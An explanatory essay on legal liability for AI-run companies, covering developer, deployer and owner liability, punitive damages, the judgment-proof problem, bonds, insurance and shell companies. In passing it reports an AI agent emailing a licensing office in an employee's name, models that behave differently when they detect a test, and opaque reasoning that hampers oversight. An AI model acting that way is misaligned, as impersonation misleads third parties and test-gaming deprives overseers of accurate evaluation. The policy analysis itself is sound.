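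Hoel and Aguirre doubt that regulators could keep up with M-corps even if the fines were high enough. They imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves assets and forms new companies. Proving intent would also be hard. Prosecutors usually look for evidence of what employees meant to do, but the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be somewhere in its AI's reasoning logs, which could run to billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

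*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that being unable to imprison an AI manager matters less because governments create companies and can dissolve them. The threat of dissolution works against a single company with a valuable licence or a reputation, but it is much less effective against a group that can replace a dissolved company within hours, because dissolving a company does not delete the software that ran it.

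Hoel and Aguirre's main proposal is to require every company registered or operating in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable person who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a licence plate links a car to its keeper. They would require AI reasoning to be readable by people, and developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability when those agents caused harm. To reach companies registered abroad, they suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could help cut M-corps off from banks.

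The effect of requiring "real control" depends on what the term means. If the person had to approve the company's decisions, AI-run firms would no longer exist. If the person only needed the power to overrule the AI manager or shut it down, such firms could continue, and the person could be blamed for ignoring a warning. The second version differs from the A-corp registry, which would name an owner who collects the profits but might have no control over how the AI behaves.

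### Developer, deployer or owner

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs are technologies that people design and use, so those people should be responsible for the harm the programs cause. They compare the programs to agents who act for somebody else and create risks, but who have no intentions.

At least three parties might be responsible: the owner, the developer that trains the model, and the deployer that puts an agent to work and chooses its instructions, tools and permissions. One company can have more than one of these roles. At the Stockholm café, Google developed the model, Andon Labs built the agent around it, and Vectorview AB operated the business.

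| | What they can do to prevent harm | What they are likely to know | What a victim usually has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train, test and restrict the model, warn users, and fix faults | How the model behaves across many users, but little about a particular job | A defect or a lack of reasonable care, and that it caused the harm |
| Deployer | Choose the agent's tasks, limit its permissions, watch it and stop it | The job and any earlier incidents, but little about the inside of the model | Careless setup or supervision, or that the agent was acting for the deployer |
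| Owner | Decide whether to run the business, how to fund it and whom to trust with it | Results and serious incidents, if anybody reports them | The owner's own carelessness, or a reason to set limited liability aside |

The café's emails to the alcohol licensing office show how these positions can change. Andon Labs may have had no particular reason to expect the first email Mona sent in an employee's name. By the second, it knew about the risk and could have made Mona's emails wait for approval, so a court could more easily have found its supervision careless. Google probably knew nothing about the café's licence, but it was better placed to know how often its model impersonates people and to train it not to.

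Legal scholars have suggested several ways to assign the cost. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares an AI to an employee. An employer has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them well. Lior would apply similar strict liability to the people an AI acts for, so the victim would not need to show that those people had supervised the AI badly.

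Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), sees less need for special rules. Herbosch analyses the economic effects of liability on developers and deployers, and concludes that AI resembles earlier products closely enough for the law to adapt. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, where a patient might have done badly even with proper treatment. Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help American victims considerably, because producers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, while a victim who claims a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative was available.

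Developers already face some risk of liability under ordinary negligence law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), warn that developers could owe substantial damages if they release powerful models without adequate precautions. A developer would be more exposed if its safety practices fell behind those of leading companies. Ramakrishnan and his coauthors also stress that the outcome would be uncertain because courts have little experience with such cases.

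Much of that uncertainty concerns foreseeability. In negligence, defendants normally pay only for kinds of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. A developer might say that nobody could have predicted the strange chain of events by which its agent hurt someone. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. American courts often require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, and a developer can foresee that an agent driving trucks might crash one even if it can't predict how. Cases are harder when nobody had associated that type of harm with the product.

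Rules that require intent raise a different problem. If fraud requires a person who meant to deceive, a firm might escape liability because its AI manager had no intentions and its human owner knew nothing. Ayres and Balkin would solve this with objective standards, under which courts ask whether conduct was reasonable or treat an actor as intending the foreseeable results of its actions. People should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose that courts use a set of factors to decide when to treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular rule. They think this achieves the practical aims of AI personhood without making the AI a person. (Nay is the entrepreneur behind Delaware's AIC plan.) Either approach solves the problem, though Ayres and Balkin's is simpler because a court need not work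 out what the AI was trying to do.

The deployer seems the best party to hold liable first, because it knows the job, can limit the agent's permissions or stop it, and could try to recover some of the money from the developer if the model was faulty. But in an AI-run firm the deployer is often the firm itself, so a victim who sues it is again relying on the firm's assets, which this approach was meant to avoid. A victim who wants a person to pay has to sue the developer, the owner or whoever set the agent up, and will usually need to prove something about that person's own conduct.

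### Paying for disasters that nearly happened

Even a rich developer could not pay for the worst disasters, and some might leave no working court to sue in, so the prospect of damages gives developers too little reason to prevent such disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to an uncompensable disaster.

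For example, suppose a fault in an AI system creates two risks:

- a 10% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 million in damage
- a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that causes $500 billion in damage

The developer can pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $51 million a year, with $1 million from the accident and $50 million from the disaster. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay only $3 million a year, because it would pay just $20 billion of the $500 billion in harm from the disaster. If removing the fault cost $20 million a year, the developer would leave it in place.

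The missing $480 billion amounts to $48 million a year in expected harm. To make up for it through the smaller accidents, the court divides by their probability:

punitive damages = $48 million ÷ 0.10 = $480 million.

After a $10 million accident, the developer would therefore owe $490 million, which it can afford. Its expected payments rise to $51 million a year, so removing the fault becomes cheaper than leaving it.

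The method depends on the smaller accidents and the disaster having the same causes. If a $5 million patch prevented the smaller accidents but not the disaster, the developer would buy the patch, avoid the punitive damages and leave most of the danger in place. The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $48 million instead of $480 million. Setting the award too high could discourage useful products, while setting it too low would leave the incentive too weak.

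American law would need to change as well. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement for these cases. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The punitive award in this example is 48 times the compensation. Courts might accept a higher ratio if the punitive damages corresponded to a risk the defendant had imposed on the public, but a defendant would appeal.

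### Rules in California and the European Union

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, as Markovic explains. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm at all, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was somebody else's.

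The statute removes a defense, but it does not create strict liability or change limited liability. If an AI-run carrier registered as a company caused an accident in California, the company would have "used" the AI and could not defend itself by blaming it. A passive owner could still argue that the company was the user and that the owner had only invested.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court judging whether an AI system was defective can consider the effects of the system's ability to keep learning after release.

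The directive also helps victims with evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant information if the victim presents a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows it is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. This could include a deployer that retrains a model.

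Many losses fall outside these rules. The directive compensates individuals for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. A supplier that lost money because an AI manager lied in a negotiation would need another basis for its claim. Developers of open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive mainly makes developers liable. Claims that an owner or deployer supervised an AI badly still depend on national law, since the European Commission dropped a separate proposal in 2025 that would have made such claims easier to prove.

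### Owners who could not have prevented the harm

Arbel and colleagues object to relying on owners because making an owner pay deters nothing if the owner could not have prevented the harm. Making many such owners pay may also discourage them from investing in AI-run firms that do more good than harm.

The objection overlooks decisions that owners make before an accident, such as whether to start the business at all. Suppose the hazardous-goods carrier earns $150,000 a year before paying any damages and still faces $200,000 in expected damages. An owner who has to pay in full will close it or never open it, even without understanding how its AI manager picks routes. An owner protected by limited liability might keep it open, because the victims would bear some of the losses.

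Owners can also choose between AI managers. If another model would halve the carrier's accident risk, an owner who pays damages in full saves an expected $100,000 a year by switching. The owner needs to know the two models' accident rates but not why they differ. Somebody has to collect and publish those rates, however, and at present an owner would have trouble finding comparable figures for rare accidents.

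This reply has limits too. If the carrier earned $300,000 a year and no safer model existed, its owner would pay the damages and carry on. That is reasonable as long as the business is worth more than the harm it causes, but the payments would not make its AI manager drive more carefully. The developer might be able to build a safer model, and would have more reason to do so if it shared the liability or if owners would pay more for one. The objection is right that owners cannot control everything an AI does, but it does not show that making them pay would have no effect.

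### Paid figureheads

A company can easily comply with a rule requiring an accountable human without giving that person any control. Companies already hire nominee directors, who lend their names to a board. LoPucki describes standard contracts under which these directors act on written instructions and resign on request. LoPucki also cites newspaper reports of two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships, far too many for one person to supervise the companies. An AI-run firm could hire a nominee as easily as a human-run firm can, and Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to prevent this.

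Company law partly solves the problem of nominees by letting courts look for whoever is really in charge. British law recognizes a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar rule in Australia, where a company's officers can include anyone able to significantly affect its financial standing. These rules work when a human gives the instructions, but if an AI gives them, there may be nobody behind the nominee for a court to find, because an AI is not a person in law.

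The law could instead make the figurehead pay. India partly does this for limited liability partnerships. If all the partners are companies, they must designate at least two humans, who are liable for any penalties imposed on the partnership for breaking the partnership statute. LoPucki notes that the designated partners' duties are otherwise ministerial, so they may have no influence over the conduct being penalized.

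Personal liability would at least make figureheads more expensive. Somebody who might have to pay for the carrier's accidents would want a fee that covered the risk, which would give the carrier a reason to reduce it. But the size of this effect depends on how much the figurehead owns. A person with $100,000 in savings who faces a 2% yearly chance of losing it all has an expected loss of $2,000 a year. The carrier could pay them $5,000, skip the $30,000 precaution and still save $25,000, while expected damages stayed at $200,000.

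Lawmakers could require the accountable person to carry insurance for large claims and to have a working way to stop the AI manager. The insurer would then have its own reason to ask whether that person understood the business and ever used the controls. Prison would threaten a poor figurehead as much as a rich one, but a criminal court would usually need proof of that person's own guilt. A figurehead who had never looked at what the company was doing could truthfully claim ignorance, and might avoid conviction unless the law also made the failure to look an offence.

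## Whether the firm could pay: the judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if their assets and insurance are smaller than the harm, as with the figurehead who has $100,000 in savings. Part of the penalty then has no effect, because people and companies cannot lose more than they have. Companies become judgment-proof more easily than people do, because limited liability lets owners choose how much of their own wealth to put at risk.

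### How much a firm must own before care pays

The standard analysis comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, compares the care that would be best for everyone with the care that an injurer with few assets would choose. The best level of care minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*,

where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets *A* are smaller than *h* instead minimizes

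*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*.

Once a harm exceeds an injurer's assets, any increase in its size gives the injurer no further reason to take care. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, injurers with fewer assets take less care, and below a certain level of assets they take none.

The hazardous-goods carrier can halve its 2% yearly chance of a $10 million accident by spending $30,000 a year on better containers. If it has only $1 million to lose, the containers save it an average of 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 a year, so it doesn't buy them. The other $90,000 of the $100,000 yearly benefit would have gone to the victims. The carrier must have more than $3 million to lose before the containers save it more than they cost.

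A firm with few assets has a stronger reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. A precaution that halves the chance of an accident also halves the firm's expected payment under strict liability, but eliminates it under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing.

| Carrier's assets | Yearly saving from the $30,000 precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving from the $30,000 precaution, negligence |
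|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $3 million | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The threshold under negligence is therefore $1.5 million, half the threshold under strict liability. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell whether the carrier was careful. A court can check which containers a truck carried, but it would have more trouble judging thousands of routing decisions.

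Shavell assumes that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that if care costs money, strict liability can lead a firm to take more care than negligence does. A court cannot take money that the firm has spent on care, so care is slightly cheaper for a firm that could lose everything. For the carrier, this effect is worth only $300 a year. It lowers the strict liability threshold from $3 million to $2.97 million, and negligence still works better.

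Raising an award above what a carrier owns does not increase what it pays. A carrier with $1 million pays $1 million whether the court awards $10 million or punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes bring the total to $490 million.

Low assets also let firms stay in business when they ought to close. Suppose the carrier earns $100,000 a year before damages. Even with the precaution, its care and expected accidents would cost $130,000 a year, so the business does more harm than good. But a carrier with $1 million in assets skips the precaution, expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages and keeps $80,000, while victims bear an expected $180,000 a year in uncompensated losses. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A negligence rule does not solve this part of the problem, because a careful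 firm does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

The incentive is weaker still for precautions that make accidents smaller instead of rarer. Suppose a fire-suppression system would cut the damage from $10 million to $2 million. A carrier with $1 million would lose everything either way, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to install the system. Kim and Koh study this kind of care in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity completely can be best.

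### Firms that own almost nothing

AI-run firms can operate with little capital. Luna's shop and Mona's café each started with $100,000 or less, though both had to pay for premises and staff. A firm that trades online could do without premises or staff. Its manager draws no salary, and it can rent compute by the hour and hire contractors by the job. If the carrier leased its trucks and kept only $100,000 in the bank, the precaution would save it $1,000 a year.

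Some human-run firms have just as few assets. But most need to keep cash on hand to cover wages and rent until customers pay, and a court can take that cash.

Borrowing further reduces what a firm has to lose. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that when an American company goes bankrupt, its secured lenders are paid before its accident victims. A carrier with $4 million in trucks and a $3.5 million loan secured on them seems to have enough assets to pass the threshold, but it has only $500,000 at stake.

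Mitja Kovač, a scholar of law and economics, applied the problem to AI in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Kovač worries that an autonomous system could cause harm it has no means to pay for, so damages would give it no reason to be careful. He therefore looks to safety regulation and to liability for the people behind the system. A robot that owns nothing is the extreme case of Shavell's model, in which *A* is zero. An A-corp or a Delaware AIC would own something, so the question is whether its assets would cover the harm it caused.

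### Future earnings, reputation and compute

A firm can lose more than its current assets. Suppose the carrier has $1 million in assets and expects $300,000 a year in profit. If it values its future profits at ten times that annual figure, the business is worth another $3 million. An accident that ended the business would then cost the carrier $4 million, so the precaution would save it $40,000 a year and be worth buying. A safety record that attracts customers adds to the amount at stake. So does access to compute, which is part of Arbel and colleagues' resource argument.

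The prospect of losing future profits deters an established firm whose AI manager cannot easily start again. But it has the same weakness as the threat of dissolution, because software that can quickly open a new company can earn most of the old one's profits there. A bad reputation also does little harm if customers know only the company's name. The public registry that Arbel and colleagues propose might help if it let customers trace a manager or an owner from one company to the next.

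Competition also limits how much future profit a firm has to lose. If anyone can start an AI-run carrier with $100,000 and no staff, new carriers will keep entering until profits are low. Firms that are already losing money, as Luna's shop and Mona's café were in the autumn of 2026, have no such profits to protect.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

Companies run by humans have long had the same incentives, and economists have looked for signs that these companies act on them. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, when the damages can be very large. A company can try to avoid those damages by leaving the dangerous stage of production to a separate firm.

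Hansmann and Kraakman report that Ringleb and Wiggins found new small firms forming noticeably faster in hazardous industries than overall industrial trends would explain. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that a very large share of these firms existed mainly to avoid liability. That goes further than the data, because entry figures do not show why the firms were formed. They also note that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the firms were subsidiaries of larger companies. The finding is mostly about how big companies divide themselves up if many were subsidiaries, and about small independent firms with little to lose if few were. A thinly funded AI-run firm is closer to the second case.

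Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found similar signs in records of toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of American states imposing strict liability for contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt the rule, which at first hid its effect. Once Alberini and Austin allowed for this, they found that strict liability made spills less serious. They also found a pattern consistent with companies moving riskier production to smaller firms, which were partly sheltered from the rule.

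In one extreme case, Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences discharged Kepone illegally into the James River, and Kepone dust covered the floor of its plant. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32, and it never paid.

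Companies do not always respond to higher liability in this way. *Liability and organizational choice* reports that oil companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 increased their liability. Its explanation is that a contractor close to insolvency takes less care, and the extra accidents can cost the hiring company more than it saved by contracting out. This protects the public only when the hiring company still bears some of the cost of accidents, so it would not restrain an AI-run firm with no larger company behind it.

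### A bond requirement in Texas

The best evidence on what happens when small firms must guarantee that they can cover their liabilities comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. A law passed in June 2001 required every producer to have a bond, which is money, or a guarantee from another company, that the state can claim if the producer fails to meet obligations such as plugging old wells, which can otherwise leak. Before the requirement, 60% of producers had yearly revenue below about $251,000 in 2010 dollars.

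In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the requirement's effects by comparing producers that already had bonds with others that did not yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price. This was possible because each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the requirement applied to them.

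Many small producers left the industry. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the requirement took effect. The figure had been 16.5% a year earlier, when the legislature passed the law, and 10% the year before that. Among the largest fifth, the share that left rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5%.

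The damage they left behind fell much more than their output. Departing producers left about 16 abandoned wells a month to the state before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Adjusted for the number of leases the producers operated, the fall was 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

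The evidence on departures is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular producers, so the blowout estimate compares the whole state before and after June 2001, and something else might also have changed then. But the other Texas rule changes of 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, and the Louisiana comparison makes a national cause less likely.

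The improvement came partly from better conduct and partly from bad operators leaving. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the research, explains that the premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Drillers with the worst records left, and production moved to larger firms that broke fewer rules. A similar requirement could keep dangerous AI-run firms out of business even if their AI managers did not respond to penalties, because a firm without a guarantor could not operate. But this screening works only if guarantors can tell safe firms from dangerous ones.

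Bonds also have to be large enough. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that state requirements were too low to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well, one with no solvent owner, in 11 of the 13 states studied. Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Producers can also transfer old wells to financially weaker companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman show in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer.

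A regulator can estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth and location. Setting a bond for an AI-run firm would be harder, because the harm might range from an unpaid supplier to a burned neighbourhood. Bonds work best for obligations that regulators can predict, such as removing equipment or refunding customers when a firm closes.

### Minimum capital

Another remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can operate. If the carrier had to hold just over $3 million, it would have enough to lose to make buying the better containers worthwhile. Delaware's draft bill takes a similar approach for AICs.

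*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that the best minimum asset requirement is smaller than the possible harm. Every requirement excludes some firms whose business is worth more than the harm they cause. Firms that own almost as much as the possible harm already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them does very little good. Shavell's earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions but whose expected losses are about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some operators who could pay the $100,000 and would take reasonable care.

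In the 2005 model, people's assets are fixed, so a capital requirement works only by keeping some people out of the activity. Real firms can often raise more money, which Shavell says is a reason to set the requirement higher. But if locking up another $2 million costs the carrier's owner 4% a year, that is $80,000 a year, more than the precaution's net benefit of $70,000 a year. The money also has to be there when the accident happens, so checking the company's assets only when it registers is not enough.

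### When insurance restores care and when it weakens it

Insurance can cover a loss larger than the firm's assets, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it voluntarily. Full cover for the careless carrier would cost at least $200,000 a year, the damages it expects to cause, but a carrier with $1 million expects to lose only $20,000 a year without insurance. In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer in this position who cares only about average gains and losses never buys cover. An AI manager instructed to maximize expected profit would make the same choice, so the law would have to make insurance compulsory. Many American states already require car owners to have insurance, and some companies, including those that transport hazardous waste, face similar requirements.

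The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can see what the firm does. Suppose that the law requires the carrier to buy $10 million of cover and that premiums equal expected damages. An insurer that can check the containers and routes charges $200,000 a year without the precaution and $100,000 with it. The carrier saves $100,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on the precaution, just as it would save $100,000 in expected damages if it could pay for the whole accident itself. An insurer that cannot check the containers and routes has to charge the same premium in both cases, so the precaution saves the carrier nothing.

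| Position of a carrier with $1 million | Yearly saving from halving the risk | Would it pay $30,000 to halve the risk? | Would it pay $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| Full cover, premium depends on precautions | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium whatever it does | $0 | No | No |

In the last case, the carrier is more dangerous with compulsory insurance than with none, because it no longer takes even the cheap precaution.

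Partial cover can also weaken care because paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. Suppose the carrier buys $5 million of cover for $100,000. A $10 million accident would still bankrupt it, but it now has only $900,000 left to lose, so halving the risk reduces its expected loss by $9,000 instead of $10,000.

Compulsory insurance still improves a firm's decision about whether to operate. A carrier that earns $100,000 a year cannot stay in business if it has to pay a $200,000 premium, or a $100,000 premium plus $30,000 for the precaution. This is true even if the insurer knows only the average risk and nothing about the carrier's own conduct. Shavell concludes that an insurance requirement is better than a pure capital requirement if insurers can observe care. In that case he also thinks it is desirable to require firms to insure for the full harm, because they can often borrow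 against future profits to pay the premiums. If insurers cannot observe care, either requirement can be better.

AI managers may be easier to observe than human ones in some ways. An insurer could read the logs of their decisions or run the same model through thousands of simulated deliveries before setting a price. It could also make cover conditional on limits, such as a list of roads the trucks may not use. But a new version of the model may not behave like the one the insurer tested, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. For rare accidents, the insurer would also have few past claims to check its estimates against.

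### Whether insurers cover AI agents

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims linked to AI, including AI agents. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026.

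One reason for caution is that many firms might use the same model. An insurer can normally expect most of its customers not to have accidents in the same year, but a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of them at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses.

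Other insurers sell cover for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses that businesses suffer when AI tools such as chatbots make mistakes. It pays when a tool performs worse than the insurer expected from its initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup launched that year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard it developed. Both involve the kind of checking that Shavell's argument requires.

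Neither product shows that an insurer would cover $10 million of accident damage caused by a carrier whose decisions no human approves. If no insurer would, a law requiring such cover would in effect ban AI-run carriers. A ban might be right for hazardous goods, where refusals could reflect a real danger, but insurers might also refuse safe firms because they have too little data to set a price. A legislature could start by requiring cover for activities in which claims are frequent and small, since insurers would learn faster from those.

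### Safety rules before an accident

Regulators can also require precautions directly. They could refuse the carrier a licence, regardless of its assets, unless it used the better containers and avoided built-up areas. Shavell sees this as an immediate solution to weak incentives, provided the regulator knows which precautions are worth taking.

A fine for breaking a safety rule can also deter a firm even if it is much smaller than the damages for an accident, because inspectors can find violations far more often than accidents occur. If they have a 50% chance each year of catching a carrier that uses cheap containers, any fine above $60,000 makes the $30,000 precaution worth buying. A carrier with $1 million could pay that fine but not $10 million in damages. Inspectors can also take a truck off the road or suspend a licence, and neither penalty depends on how much the company owns.

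This works best for precautions that an inspector can see. For much of what an AI manager does, such as deciding when a driver should turn back in bad weather, a regulator would have to test the manager itself and retest it after updates. Rules also don't solve the problem of excessive activity. The carrier that earns $100,000 a year could follow every rule, spend $30,000 on the precaution and keep $70,000, even though its remaining accidents would cause an expected $100,000 in harm each year. A regulator could address this by combining the rules with compulsory insurance under strict liability. The insurance would add the expected harm to the carrier's costs, and the rules would keep its trucks out of built-up areas.

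## Whether assets can be kept out of reach in shell companies

Capital and insurance requirements usually apply to one company at a time, but an owner can spread a single business over many companies. Some may be shell companies, which have little property or activity of their own and exist to hold a contract, an asset or a risk. Asset partitioning means dividing property among legal entities so that one entity's creditors cannot reach another's assets. It can weaken deterrence even if the group has plenty of money.

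### Protecting the owner and protecting the firm

*The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of asset partitioning, and an ordinary corporation has both. Defensive partitioning, such as limited liability, protects the owners' assets from the firm's creditors. Affirmative partitioning protects the firm's assets from the owners' creditors. If the owner of the hazardous-goods carrier stops paying a personal loan, the bank cannot seize the carrier's trucks. At most it can take the owner's shares, and the carrier's own creditors still have first claim on the trucks.

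Affirmative partitioning helps accident victims when the carrier is one company, because it keeps the trucks available for the carrier's debts. Combined with limited liability, it works against victims when one person owns several companies. Suppose company A's truck injures someone, and the same owner's company B has money. Limited liability stops the victim from collecting A's debt from the owner. Even a victim with a judgment against the owner could reach B's money only after B's creditors were paid.

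Lenders can get around limited liability by contract. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* points out that banks routinely lend to small companies only if the owners personally guarantee the loan. An owner can therefore be personally liable to the bank, while a person hit by the company's truck can claim only against the company.

Companies can also protect their owners by contract. English manufacturing companies could not get limited liability by registering until 1855, so some wrote it into their contracts with creditors, and a court upheld such a clause in 1852. But a company cannot make a contract in advance with everyone it might injure, so only the law can protect owners from accident victims' claims. Hansmann and Kraakman think it should not, because this protection encourages businesses to choose a legal form that makes other people bear the cost of accidents. They suspect the protection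 is a historical accident from a time when damages were rarely large enough to bankrupt a company. They would make shareholders pay any damages the company cannot, in proportion to their shares. This would be easiest to apply to an AI-run firm with a single owner, although that owner might also have little money.

### Ten carriers instead of one

With $5 million in assets, the carrier takes the $30,000 precaution because halving its accident risk saves it $50,000 a year. The owner could instead divide the business equally among ten companies, each with $500,000 in assets and a tenth of the trucks.

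| | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of each company | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Yearly cost of the precaution to each | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly saving from the precaution to each | $50,000 | $500 |
| Does it take the precaution? | Yes | No |
| Expected yearly harm from the whole business | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly damages paid by the whole business | $50,000 | $10,000 |

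Dividing the carrier into ten companies cuts each one's risk and cost of care to a tenth, but one truck can still cause a $10 million accident. Each company therefore needs more than $3 million in assets before the precaution is worth buying, just as the single carrier did, and the ten together would need more than $30 million. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would save each company $1,000 a year, which is still too little to justify buying it.

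The owner also gains from the division if each of the nine extra companies costs less than about $7,800 a year to run. The single company spends $80,000 a year on the precaution and expected damages, while the ten companies together spend $10,000 on expected damages and nothing on the precaution. The division raises victims' expected uncompensated harm from $50,000 to $190,000 a year.

New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). The company that owned the taxi in the case had two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000. A pedestrian hit by the taxi sued Carlton, alleging that he held shares in ten such companies. The court refused to make Carlton pay merely because the company had too little money, and said the legislature could raise the insurance minimum if it was too low. It did allow the pedestrian to file a new complaint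 alleging that Carlton had really run the business as an individual.

### The "Death of Liability" debate

In 1996 LoPucki predicted that large American companies would increasingly arrange their affairs so that courts could not collect from them. They could profit without leaving assets for a court to take, either by borrowing against everything they owned or by having one company run the risky business while a related company held the valuable property.

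Keeping assets in separate companies used to require expensive paperwork, because courts treat companies as separate only if they operate separately. A corporate group saves money by keeping its cash in one pool, but this makes it look like a single company. LoPucki argued that computers had removed the difficulty by recording every payment from the pool as an interest-bearing loan between two companies. The group's managers could work with one fund, and a court would still treat the companies as separate.

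The largest companies could save only modest amounts by avoiding liability. LoPucki cited a survey in which liability cost companies an average of about 0.26% of revenue, or $5 million a year for a company with revenue of about $2 billion. Smaller companies could save a larger share of revenue, since liability insurance premiums were 0.75% of revenue at companies with revenue of $100 million but less than 0.1% at those with $5 billion.

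White replied in *Corporate judgment proofing* that financial data on almost all American public companies showed they were not behaving as LoPucki described. According to Schwarcz's summary in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, median assets stayed near 1.75 times liabilities, companies carried about as much liability insurance in 1995 as in 1981, and fewer had significant secured debt. White also found no significant trend toward more subsidiaries among 22 companies engaged in risky activities. Some parent companies had paid for harm their subsidiaries caused, as Union Carbide did after the Bhopal disaster.

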